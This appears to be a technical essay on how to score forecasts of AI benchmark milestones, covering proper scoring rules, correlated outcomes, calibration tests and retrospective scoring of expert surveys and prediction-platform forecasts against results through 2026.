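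To remove the incentive, the scorer divides by the question's scheduled length instead of its actual length. Each day's weight is then fixed in advance, and the days after an early "yes" add zero to everyone's score. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, the first two weeks would always have a weight of 2/52, and the best report would be 10%. Metaculus divides by scheduled length, so a forecaster who was right about a question that resolved early receives a surprisingly small score. The many zeros after the resolution pull the average towards zero, which on Metaculus's scale is the score for guessing at random.

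Snapshots seem better than time averages for most comparisons of AI forecasts. Many published forecasts change only a few times a year, so a time average adds little. A snapshot also makes clear how far ahead each person was forecasting.

### How much a confident mistake should cost

The random walk's 98.5% chance that AI reaches the target within 24 months falls to 93% once the forecaster allows for estimation error. The two scoring rules treat these forecasts very differently:

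| Forecast | Brier, reached | Brier, missed | Logarithmic, reached | Logarithmic, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0.0002 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 4.20 |
| 93% | 0.005 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 2.66 |

If 93% is correct, the overconfident forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.068, which is 5% worse than the other's 0.065. The expected logarithmic scores are 0.31 and 0.25, a 21% difference. The logarithmic score therefore makes it easier to identify a forecaster who ignored estimation error, though a single missed deadline can dominate the average.

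The Brier score hardly distinguishes between extreme probabilities, even when one is hundreds of times smaller than the other. The random walk gives a chance of about 0.002% that AI reaches the target within three months. If that happened, the Brier score would be 1.00, while a forecast of 1% would get 0.98. The logarithmic scores would be 10.7 and 4.6. Whether the larger logarithmic penalty is fair depends on whether the forecaster meant the 0.002% literally. A process model can produce such a number from the tail of a bell curve even if nobody has checked that the curve's assumptions hold there.

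Metaculus limits probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the largest logarithmic penalty on a yes-or-no question is 6.9 before it rescales the scores. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the forecast is right and worsens it by 2.3 if it is wrong. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below about 1 in 255.

The choice between the rules also depends on how people will use the forecasts. A government might take a precaution if the probability of a milestone exceeds some threshold, which is low if the burden of the precaution is small compared with the harm it prevents. Gneiting and Raftery explain that each proper score for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a set of weights on such thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold q a weight of 1 / (q(1 − q)), so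 a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The logarithmic score therefore suits decisions in which even a small chance of an early arrival would justify acting, such as preparing for a dangerous capability. The Brier score may better suit someone planning an ordinary product around a new AI system.

For arrival distributions, the logarithmic score also differs from the CRPS in being *local*, which means it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), it is the only proper score for continuous quantities with this property. Suppose two forecasters each gave 5% to the month in which AI reached the target, but the first put the remaining 95% in the months around it and the second put it 20 years later. Both get a logarithmic score of 3.0 for the month, but the first has a much better CRPS. The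 paper supports local scores on the ground that probabilities given to things that didn't happen should not matter. Gneiting and Raftery report that many weather forecasters instead want credit for near misses.

There is a strong case for giving forecasts of arrival dates credit for near misses. People who rely on a forecast of AI progress have many different deadlines, and a distribution that is two months off misleads far fewer of them than one that is 20 years off. The CRPS reflects this because it adds up the errors over all deadlines. It also works for forecasts that consist of simulated dates or put a lump of probability on an expected release date, while the logarithmic score needs a density. If everyone knows that a new model will appear on a certain day, forecasters can earn an almost unlimited logarithmic score by putting a very narrow spike of density on that day. Gneiting and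 Raftery mention a 2005 forecasting competition that had this kind of problem. Scoring the probability of each month instead of the density prevents it.

The CRPS is measured in months, so when a scorer averages it over several milestones, a two-year error on one distant milestone outweighs one-month errors on 20 nearer ones. The scorer can correct for this by giving later deadlines less weight in the integral. The score remains proper as long as the scorer fixes the weights in advance, but forecasters then have less reason to think hard about later deadlines.

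## Telling a wrong model from bad luck

Under the random walk, the running example has a 26% chance of arriving within nine months. If each quarter's shock partly carries over to the next, the true chance is 35%. A forecaster who leaves out this correlation will wrongly state 26%, but a single arrival or miss is compatible with either figure, so only an average over many forecasts can show the difference.

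### The price of a wrong probability

Stating p when the true probability is q raises the expected Brier score by (p − q)². The expected logarithmic score rises by

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With 26% stated and 35% true, the two losses are 0.008 and 0.020.

Luck easily hides losses of this size. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work out by how much. They designed a benchmark that scores AI systems on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. If one forecaster says p and another says b about the same question, the difference between their Brier scores has a variance of

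4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

When two forecasts are 26% and 35% and the true probability is 35%, the difference between their scores on one question has a standard deviation of 0.086, more than ten times the expected difference. The average difference over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.086/√n, so the expected difference reaches two standard errors at about 450 questions. With that many questions, the observed difference has only a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 900 questions.

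The next table repeats the calculation for other errors the random walk could make in the running example. The last two columns give the number of independent questions needed for the expected loss to reach two standard errors.

| Deadline and true process | Stated | True | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Questions, Brier | Questions, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months, correlated steps | 26% | 35% | 0.008 | 0.020 | 450 | 425 |
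| 12 months, one-way progress | 57% | 45% | 0.014 | 0.029 | 275 | 275 |
| 18 months, rate of 10 or 18 | 91% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.039 | 290 | 240 |
| 18 months, two large jumps a year | 91% | 59% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 38 | 27 |

Switching to the logarithmic score hardly helps for probabilities in the middle of the range, but it helps more near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster says 1% and the true probability is 10%, telling the error from bad luck takes about 180 questions with the Brier score and about 100 with the logarithmic score.

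Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of a significant result requires 348 questions when the better forecaster's advantage is 0.02, and 1,392 when it is 0.01. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of questions because they hold the gap between the two forecasts at 15 points. If the better forecaster is exactly right, the advantage is the square of the gap, so halving the advantage only doubles the number of questions. They also simulated forecasters with some knowledge of the true probabilities. After about 350 questions, three of these forecasters were ahead of the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

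Showing that a 26% forecast is wrong takes much less data than showing that a 35% forecast is better. If 26% is right, the share of milestones that arrive in time has a standard error of 4.5 points over 95 independent questions, so a true rate of 35% lies two standard errors away. Comparing scores takes more data because the two forecasters tie when 30.5% of the milestones arrive in time, so the scorer has to distinguish 35% from 30.5%, a gap half as large.

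### Why forty milestones may count as three

All these numbers are valid only if the questions are independent, and AI milestones are far from independent. When a single model raised METR's highest measured time horizon from 12.0 hours to 17.4, it passed 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 hours at once. Five separate questions about those thresholds would have been settled by the same event.

Outcomes for different deadlines on the same measure are also correlated. In the running example, the correlation between arrival within 9 months and arrival within 12 months is 0.51.

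If every pair of n outcomes has the same correlation ρ, their average is as noisy as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. This is the *effective sample size*. For 40 milestones it falls quickly:

| Correlation between outcomes | Effective number of milestones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

Adding milestones doesn't solve the problem, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between milestones. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand milestones count as fewer than ten independent ones.

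A shared change of trend is enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose 40 benchmarks share one trend, equally likely to be 10 or 18 points a year, and each has 14 points to go and its own independent shocks. Each milestone's chance of arriving within 12 months is again 27% or 83%, depending on the trend, and 55% overall. The variance between these two chances is 0.28², and the total variance of an outcome is 0.55 × 0.45, so the correlation is 0.32. At that correlation, the 40 milestones provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

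Banks have the same problem when they check forecasts of how many borrowers will default, because a recession affects all the borrowers. They usually use the binomial test, which compares the number of defaults with the number forecast and assumes that borrowers default independently. Tasche, in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, argues that this test is unreliable for loans because defaults are correlated. It can fail badly for AI milestones, as the example of the two rates shows. The expected number of arrivals there is 22 out of 40, and the test accepts anything from 16 to 28. The actual number will probably be near 11 or near 33, so the test rejects the correct forecast of 55% about 96% of the time.

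Tasche's remedy is to include the shared shock in the model. In *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011), whether a borrower defaults depends on one factor common to all borrowers and one specific to that borrower. For AI milestones, the common factor might be a new training method that every developer adopts. The outcomes are less correlated than the underlying progress. If each milestone has a 50% chance, a correlation of 0.5 in progress becomes 0.33 in the yes-or-no outcomes. Correlation over time also matters, and *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, corrects the binomial test for both kinds of correlation at once.

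Dependence between outcomes is less of a problem when comparing two forecasters if neither is always more optimistic. A surprise that brings many milestones forward then raises each forecaster's score relative to the other's on some questions and lowers it on others. But if one forecaster gives the higher probability on every question, the score differences are as correlated as the outcomes.

### Resampling by cluster

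Nobody knows ρ for AI milestones, so a scorer needs a standard error that doesn't depend on guessing it. One way is to resample groups of related milestones:

1. Calculate the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each milestone.
2. Put milestones that could share a shock into the same cluster, for example all coding benchmarks with deadlines in the same half-year.
3. Draw clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Keep all the milestones in each drawn cluster.
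4. Average the score differences in this new sample.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the averages is the standard error.

Suppose that 40 milestones form eight clusters of five, with average differences of 0.09, −0.05, 0.06, 0.02, −0.04, 0.08, −0.03 and 0.03. The overall average is 0.020. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.06, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.0095, and the lead looks significant at 2.1 standard errors. Resampling by cluster gives a standard error of 0.018, so the lead is only 1.1 standard errors. Even 0.018 is slightly too small, because there are only eight clusters.

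Choosing the clusters takes judgement. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020), a study of economic forecasts for many countries, distinguishes errors that are related within a group from common shocks, such as the global financial crisis, that affect every country. Clustering accounts for the first kind. If a change in the rate of AI progress affects every benchmark over the same two years, the whole data set is one cluster, and resampling by cluster returns the same data each time.

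The alternative is simulation, which Farmer and Lafond used to test their models. The scorer simulates all the milestones together, including the shocks they share. If the real score is worse than 95% of the simulated ones, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Farmer and Lafond chose this method partly because their hindcasts overlapped, both in the data used for estimation and in the years forecast. Long records also supplied far more hindcasts than short ones. The price of milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts. Giving each technology equal weight did not change the results much.

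### Start with a simple baseline

A Brier score of 0.15 is excellent if the milestones had even chances, but poor if each had a 95% chance, since a forecaster who knew those odds would expect 0.05. So the first test is to score a simple baseline on the same questions. The random walk with drift is a good baseline if there is a measured trend, and a constant hazard is a good one if there isn't. A forecaster who can't beat the baseline hasn't shown that the extra complexity helps, though with few milestones a good forecaster can also lose by chance.

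The standard significance test for such comparisons, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the average score difference by a standard error that allows for correlation between successive forecasts. It may miss a real advantage over a naive baseline. As *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) explains, naive forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction for long stretches, which makes the score differences strongly dependent. An old trend line that AI progress has outpaced would be wrong in this way.

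Taggart and colleagues accounted for both kinds of dependence when they compared their two flood-forecasting systems. They averaged the scores over eight locations at each issue time, so that a storm over the whole river basin didn't count eight times, and then used a version of the test that allows for correlation over time. For minor floods, the better system's lead had a p-value of 0.031. When they scored only the part of each distribution between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the same system was still ahead, but the p-value rose to 0.171.

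### Check calibration at each horizon

If a baseline scores better than the forecasts, a useful second step in finding out why is to group the forecasts by how far away their deadlines were, add up the stated probabilities in each group, and compare each total with the number of milestones in that group that arrived on time.

In the running example, a forecaster who assumes a drift of 14 points a year, a volatility of 5 and independent shocks would see these shares of arrivals if one assumption were wrong:

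| True process | By 9 months | By 12 months | By 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the forecaster assumes | 26% | 57% | 91% |
| Volatility of 10 | 46% | 63% | 82% |
| Drift of 18 points a year | 51% | 83% | 99% |
| Correlated shocks (θ = 0.5) | 35% | 59% | 86% |

If the forecaster sets the volatility too low, more milestones will arrive early than forecast and fewer will arrive late. If the drift is too low, more will arrive than forecast at every horizon. Ignoring the correlation between shocks produces a milder version of the low-volatility pattern. Pooling the horizons would hide much of that pattern, since the excess of arrivals at nine months would partly cancel the shortfall at 18.

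*Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018), a study of predictions for patients, describes a test for a single horizon. With n forecasts that average p, and O arrivals, each group contributes

(O − np)² / (np(1 − p)).

If a forecaster gives each of 40 milestones a 26% chance of arriving within nine months and 14 arrive, that is 1.3 standard deviations above the expected 10.4, or a chi-squared statistic of 1.7. Chance would easily explain a gap of that size even if the milestones were independent.

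Scorers more often group forecasts by stated probability, which splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on the share of milestones that arrived. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated those that arrived from those that didn't. Small samples inflate the calibration error. With ten groups and 350 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a calibration error of about 0.005 by chance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulated forecasters, apart from one that guessed at random, had calibration errors from 0.005 to 0.012, so their ranking on calibration is mostly noise. With 40 milestones, the error from chance would be about 0.04, five times the loss from forecasting 26% instead of 35%.

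Forecasters who are well calibrated at short horizons may not be well calibrated at long ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make this point about forecasters who do well on precise, short-term benchmark questions and then predict human-level AI. One reason is that ignoring correlated shocks leads to errors only at longer horizons.

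### See where the arrivals fall

Grouping by horizon uses only a few deadlines from each distribution. A third test uses the arrival date, and looks up the probability the forecast had given to arrival by then. For the random walk, this is 47% for an arrival at 11 months and 73% for one at 14 months. If the distributions are right, these percentages are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, whatever the time scale of each milestone, so a quarter of the arrivals should fall in each quarter of that range.

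| True process | Earliest quarter | Second | Third | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the forecaster assumes | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Volatility of 10 | 46% | 14% | 13% | 28% |
| Drift of 18 points a year | 50% | 28% | 16% | 6% |
| Correlated shocks (θ = 0.5) | 34% | 20% | 19% | 27% |

When a model has too little volatility, too few arrivals fall in the middle of the distribution, and when it has too little drift, too many fall at the early end. If the milestones are independent and have all arrived, a chi-squared test on the four counts has an 80% chance of detecting the wrong drift with about 25 milestones, the wrong volatility with about 40, and the missing correlation with about 180.

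Open milestones again need separate treatment. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* uses a method called *D-calibration*, which divides each open milestone among the parts of the forecast distribution where its arrival could still fall. If a forecast gave a milestone a 57% chance of arriving within 12 months and it is still open after that time, its arrival must fall in the remaining 43% of the distribution. The milestone therefore counts as 0.42 of an arrival in the third quarter of the distribution (50% to 75%) and 0.58 in the last.

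This assumes that the forecast being tested is right. If most milestones are still open soon after the forecasts, each open one adds almost equally to every quarter, so the result looks even however bad the forecasts are. *A-calibration* (Simonsen and Waagepetersen, 2025) leaves the open cases out of the counts and lowers the expected number of arrivals to match. In simulations with up to half the cases open, this test detected wrong models at least as often as D-calibration in every setting. It is the better choice for AI milestones because many will still be open when someone scores them. Both tests assume independent cases, so the scorer should still get the p-value by simulating all the milestones together.

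Passing such a test doesn't make a forecast useful. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, the forecaster with little information gave every event the same distribution. This forecaster would pass, because that distribution was correct for the events as a whole. But its average CRPS was 1.37 months, compared with 0.50 for the best-informed forecaster. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating survival models, notes that calibration tests of this kind are not proper scoring rules. A scorer can use them to diagnose problems with a forecast, but should rank forecasters by their scores.

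### Score several models on the same milestones

The last test in the sequence changes one assumption at a time. The scorer recomputes every forecast with correlated steps, one-way progress or large jumps, again using only data available on the day of the forecast, and scores all the versions against the same outcomes. If every version predicts arrivals too late, the most likely cause is the estimated drift. If adding correlation improves the scores for distant deadlines but doesn't change those for the next quarter, the shocks probably persist.

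The logarithmic score is convenient because differences in it translate into odds. If one model's total score on independent questions is better by 3, the outcomes favour it by e³, or about 20 to 1. When the comparison is between correlated steps and the plain random walk at nine months, the expected gain is 0.020 a question, so a lead of 3 would take about 150 questions.

This sum isn't valid for related milestones, but the models can forecast them jointly. If two benchmarks share a rate that is equally likely to be 10 or 18 points a year, the chance that both gain 14 points within a year is 38%. A model that gives each benchmark the same 55% chance but treats them as independent puts the joint chance at 30%. Scoring the joint outcomes tests the assumed dependence, which separate scores for the two benchmarks can't do. But a change of trend that affects both benchmarks is still only one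 event, so a scorer also needs forecasts from different periods.

### Score the values as well

A yes-or-no outcome is the same whether AI misses the target by a tenth of a point or by ten points. The scorer usually has the actual value too, and discarding it loses a lot of information. In the running example, recording only whether the level is above the target after nine months keeps about half of the value's information about the drift and a sixth of its information about the volatility. After 12 months, when the trend meets the target, it keeps 64% of the information about the drift and none about the volatility, because the chance of being above the target is 50% however large the noise is.

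The value can be scored with the CRPS, measured in points instead of months. For diagnosis, Farmer and Lafond's approach is more direct: compare the squared errors with the size that the model predicts at each horizon. If the forecaster again assumes a drift of 14, a volatility of 5 and independent shocks, the squared errors will on average exceed the prediction by these factors:

| Forecast horizon | Volatility of 6.7 | Correlated shocks (θ = 0.5) | Drift of 18 points a year |
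|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 quarters | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 quarters | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 quarters | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The three mistakes look almost the same after a year, so a yes-or-no record for one-year deadlines would be unlikely to distinguish them. Forecasters can tell them apart by comparing errors at short and long horizons. A wrong drift also pushes the errors in one direction, here towards more progress than forecast. Farmer and Lafond looked for such a bias and found no statistically significant one up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons progress was somewhat slower than forecast, though few of their records reach that far.

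Values are also available sooner than outcomes. A forecast that AI will gain 14 points within two years may stay open for most of that time, but each quarter's score already tests the drift and volatility that the forecast assumes. These scores are a weaker test of how a model handles rare breakthroughs, since it can predict ordinary quarters well and still give the wrong probability to a sudden jump past the target.

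## How past forecasts of AI milestones have scored

Few published forecasts of AI milestones include an arrival distribution. Some give two or three dates with probabilities, others give a single expected score, and many give no probability at all. Anyone who scores them has to fill in the missing probabilities, and how they do so can change a Brier score as much as a real difference in skill would.

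### The 2016 expert survey

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top-40 hit. In one version of the question, respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do the task. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) scored the median answers 6.5 years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab could do it in less than a year. Levermore therefore used the probabilities for 5.5 years after the survey and checked what AI had publicly done by February 2023. AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because some tasks were hard to judge.

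Levermore turned the dates into probabilities by rounding down. If the experts gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore counted its probability at 5.5 years as 10%. A straight line between the two points would give 24%, and a constant hazard through the ten-year point would give 32%. If AI could do the task by then, the three conversions give Brier scores of 0.81, 0.57 and 0.47.

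One reader of the study suggested using the constant hazard for the other version of the question, in which respondents gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. None of those deadlines had passed in 2023. The same reader doubted that a constant hazard was reasonable for such tasks, and the reply was that it was better than nothing. In the example above, it would put the chance at 19% after three years, whereas the experts said 10%. The ten-year answers came due in 2026, so a scorer can now use them without conversion.

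The two versions can also give different forecasts for the same task. For the top-40 hit, the median date for a 50% chance was ten years away, but respondents asked for the probability within ten years gave 27.5%. With a constant hazard, those answers imply probabilities of 32% and 16% at 5.5 years. AI Impacts had found that people consistently expect later dates when asked for a probability. In a sample of ten tasks, Levermore found that asking for a probability gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

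The medians' overall Brier score was 0.19. Answering 31% every time, the share of tasks that AI had done, would have scored 0.21, though nobody knew that share in 2016. Levermore also tested altered forecasts:

| Change to the experts' dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times sooner or later | 0.26–0.27 |
| Swapped at random between tasks | 0.31 |

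The last row suggests that the experts had some idea which tasks AI would do first. Their general pace also seems about right, since moving the dates slightly in either direction made the score worse. Moving them later worsened it more, perhaps because rounding down had already made the forecasts too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the same milestones and also concluded that the experts had got the pace "just right".

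### Is 0.207 near chance?

Metaculus scored its users' forecasts on every resolved question in its AI categories. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. In an earlier analysis of fewer questions, the community had scored 0.237, and critics called its performance near chance.

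Metaculus replied with a simulation showing that if the community's probabilities had been exactly right, it would still have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time, because many of those probabilities were close to 50%. The record is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, though that alone doesn't show that the forecasts contained any information.

The same simulation supports a better argument that the forecasts were informed. It implies that if the probabilities were right, their expected score was below 0.207, at least 0.043 better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If every question had been a coin toss, their expected score would have been above 0.29, worse than 0.25 by the same amount. The actual score of 0.207 is much closer to what informed forecasts would be expected to score.

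On 88 questions about a quantity or a date, the community's CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range. That is a 44% improvement over the baseline, against 17% for the yes-or-no questions. But an even spread is easy to beat when the question writer has chosen a wide range. The questions also covered company funding, export bans and new laws, so neither score measures only forecasts of capability milestones.

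### Five benchmarks in 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, ran a narrower survey. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores AI would achieve on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, most respondents who had worked in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

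Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method to forecast three of the same benchmarks. They first tested six methods on 38 language models, fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the performance of the best later ones. A curve that predicted scores directly from release dates had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Another approach was to predict a general measure of ability first, then use it to predict the benchmark score. The typical error was 8.2 points when that measure summarized other benchmarks and 9.5 points when it was Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. They used Elo for their forecasts because it was available for almost all leading models.

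The next table compares both sets of forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The figures from Pimpale and colleagues are for January 2026. The researchers assumed that developers would make a real effort to get the best performance from their models, except on RE-Bench, where the data came from tests with little such effort.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Survey median | Statistical forecast | Result |
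|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The survey did very well on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and badly on Cybench. The statistical method made similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, although it used release dates and ratings rather than people's opinions. Its 16-point error on Cybench was well above its typical error in the tests, some of which covered only two months. For RE-Bench, it put the date for a score of 1, the level of an expert's reference solution, at around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI reached that score at least a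 year before the central date. The interval spanned almost eight years, so it was very likely to include the actual date.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, with coverage ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This is only weak evidence of good calibration, because the 684 intervals were scored against just five outcomes, one per benchmark. Other groups have done worse. Carlini, in *forecasting ai 2025 update*, asked readers for 90% intervals and found that on one question about programming contests, at most half of the intervals could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

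In four of the survey's questions, respondents directly estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise a risk rating for its models by a deadline. The question on persuasion was void. For the other three, the median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) said in May 2025 that they expected to void the question on chemical, biological and nuclear risks too, because OpenAI had changed its categories. Without that question, the average would have been 0.14.

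The benchmark results depend on similar decisions. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI notes that stronger models went untested. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July. The starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's internal tests, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose results are often lower. Costa planned to forecast AI milestones but audited the measurements instead, for similar reasons.

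### Turning two survey medians into probabilities

The first-passage formula converts a median score into the probability of reaching a milestone by its deadline. The example below uses the logit scale, on which equal steps near the maximum score remove equal shares of the remaining errors. It assumes a volatility of 0.5 a year and a deadline one year away.

For SWE-bench Verified, the survey median of 88% implies a rise from 0.93 to 1.99 in logits, a drift of 1.06. A threshold of 85% is 0.80 above the start, and the formula gives a 78% chance that AI reaches it within the year, but AI did not reach it. For Cybench, the median of 62% implies a drift of 1.11. A threshold of 70% is 1.47 above the start, and the formula gives a 30% chance of reaching it, which AI did.

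This calculation assumes that the trend line ends the year at the median forecast. But the survey question was about the best score at any time up to 31 December. A random walk whose trend ends at 88% has a 59% chance of reaching 88% at some point, which makes 88% too low to be the median of the best score. The chance drops to 50% if the trend ends at 86.7%, and the probability for the 85% threshold then falls to 71%. The same correction lowers the Cybench probability from 30% to 22%.

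The assumed volatility also makes a large difference:

| Volatility | SWE-bench 85%, trend ends at median | SWE-bench 85%, corrected | Cybench 70%, trend ends at median | Cybench 70%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88% | 85% | 9% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 71% | 30% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 77% | 63% | 49% | 33% |

With the corrected probabilities, the average Brier score for the two thresholds is 0.79 at a volatility of 0.25, 0.56 at 0.5 and 0.42 at 1.0. Choosing the volatility with the best score would unfairly favor the forecasters, because it would give them the uncertainty they turned out to need. The survey's four percentage benchmarks provide a rough check on the assumed volatility. In logits, the median forecasts missed by −0.55 on SWE-bench Verified, 1.03 on Cybench, 0.57 on OSWorld and 0.03 on FrontierMath, where a positive number means AI did better than forecast. The typical error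 is 0.65, so 0.5 was a reasonable assumption, if slightly low.

The starting scores are also open to dispute. The 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified was o3's best of five attempts, and Binksmith and colleagues accepted only single attempts. By that standard, the best score in December 2024 was 62%. On Cybench, OpenAI's o1 had already scored 45% in a US government test, but the organizers didn't know this and told respondents 35%. Starting from 62% changes the uncorrected probability for SWE-bench Verified only from 78% to 76%, and starting from 45% changes the one for Cybench only from 30% to 32%. The effect is small because the median fixes where the trend ends. The starting score would matter far more for a forecast that extrapolated a growth rate from it.

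### Thresholds chosen after the outcome

These two scores are bad, but they are not a fair test of the forecasters, because the thresholds of 85% and 70% were chosen after the results were known. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey median was 88% and the result was 80.9%, so any threshold between the two had a forecast probability above 50%, and AI missed it. On Cybench, any threshold between 62% and 82% had a forecast probability below 50%, and AI reached it. Picking thresholds in these gaps always gives Brier scores above 0.25, whatever the volatility.

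Other thresholds make the same forecasts look excellent:

| Threshold | Probability | Reached? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 80% | 92% | Yes | 0.01 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 85% | 71% | No | 0.51 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | 33% | No | 0.11 |
| Cybench, 50% | 86% | Yes | 0.02 |
| Cybench, 70% | 22% | Yes | 0.60 |
| Cybench, 90% | practically 0% | No | 0.00 |

The average score is 0.56 with thresholds of 85% and 70%, and 0.01 with thresholds of 80% and 50%.

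Averaging the Brier score over all thresholds from 0% to 100% removes the need to choose one. This average is again the CRPS, now applied to a benchmark score at a fixed date. With a volatility of 0.5 and the corrected trend, it is 0.044 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.145 for Cybench, or 4.4 and 14.5 percentage points. The medians alone missed by 7.1 and 20 points. Forecasts of no change from 71.7% and 35% would have missed by 9.2 and 47 points.

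The survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was therefore fairly good, and its Cybench forecast was poor but much better than a forecast of no progress. The average still depends on the scale, because weighting percentage points equally gives thresholds near 100% less weight than weighting logits equally would. But a scorer can choose the scale before seeing any results, and that choice leaves much less room for picking a favourable answer.

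A subtler version of the problem affects a forecasting tournament held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
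|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Brier scores for reaching a milestone don't suit the three benchmark forecasts, because each threshold is the actual result and AI was bound to reach it. If the percentages are the chances of a score at least that high, a well-calibrated forecaster would give 50% on average, and often much less on a single benchmark. The experts averaged 30% on the three and the superforecasters 12%. Both averages are low, but with only three results, bad luck could explain the experts' average. Brier scores do suit the Olympiad question, because the forecasters knew the milestone in advance. For a medal by July 2025, the experts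 score 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In one round, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, and 33% at the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

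Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most panellists expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, while Todd forecast six, with a range of about five to nine. AI passed three hours in April, and Todd's forecast still looked on track in October. Of five forecasts he reviewed, three results were within his intervals and two were far above them.

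FrontierMath was one of the two misses. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so AI's 94% score by September may not be comparable with forecasts made a year earlier. But the corrections can't explain the whole miss. Even if AI could have solved none of the faulty problems before the corrections, solving 94% of the rest would have given it a score of about 55% on the full set, far above Todd's forecast of 32%.

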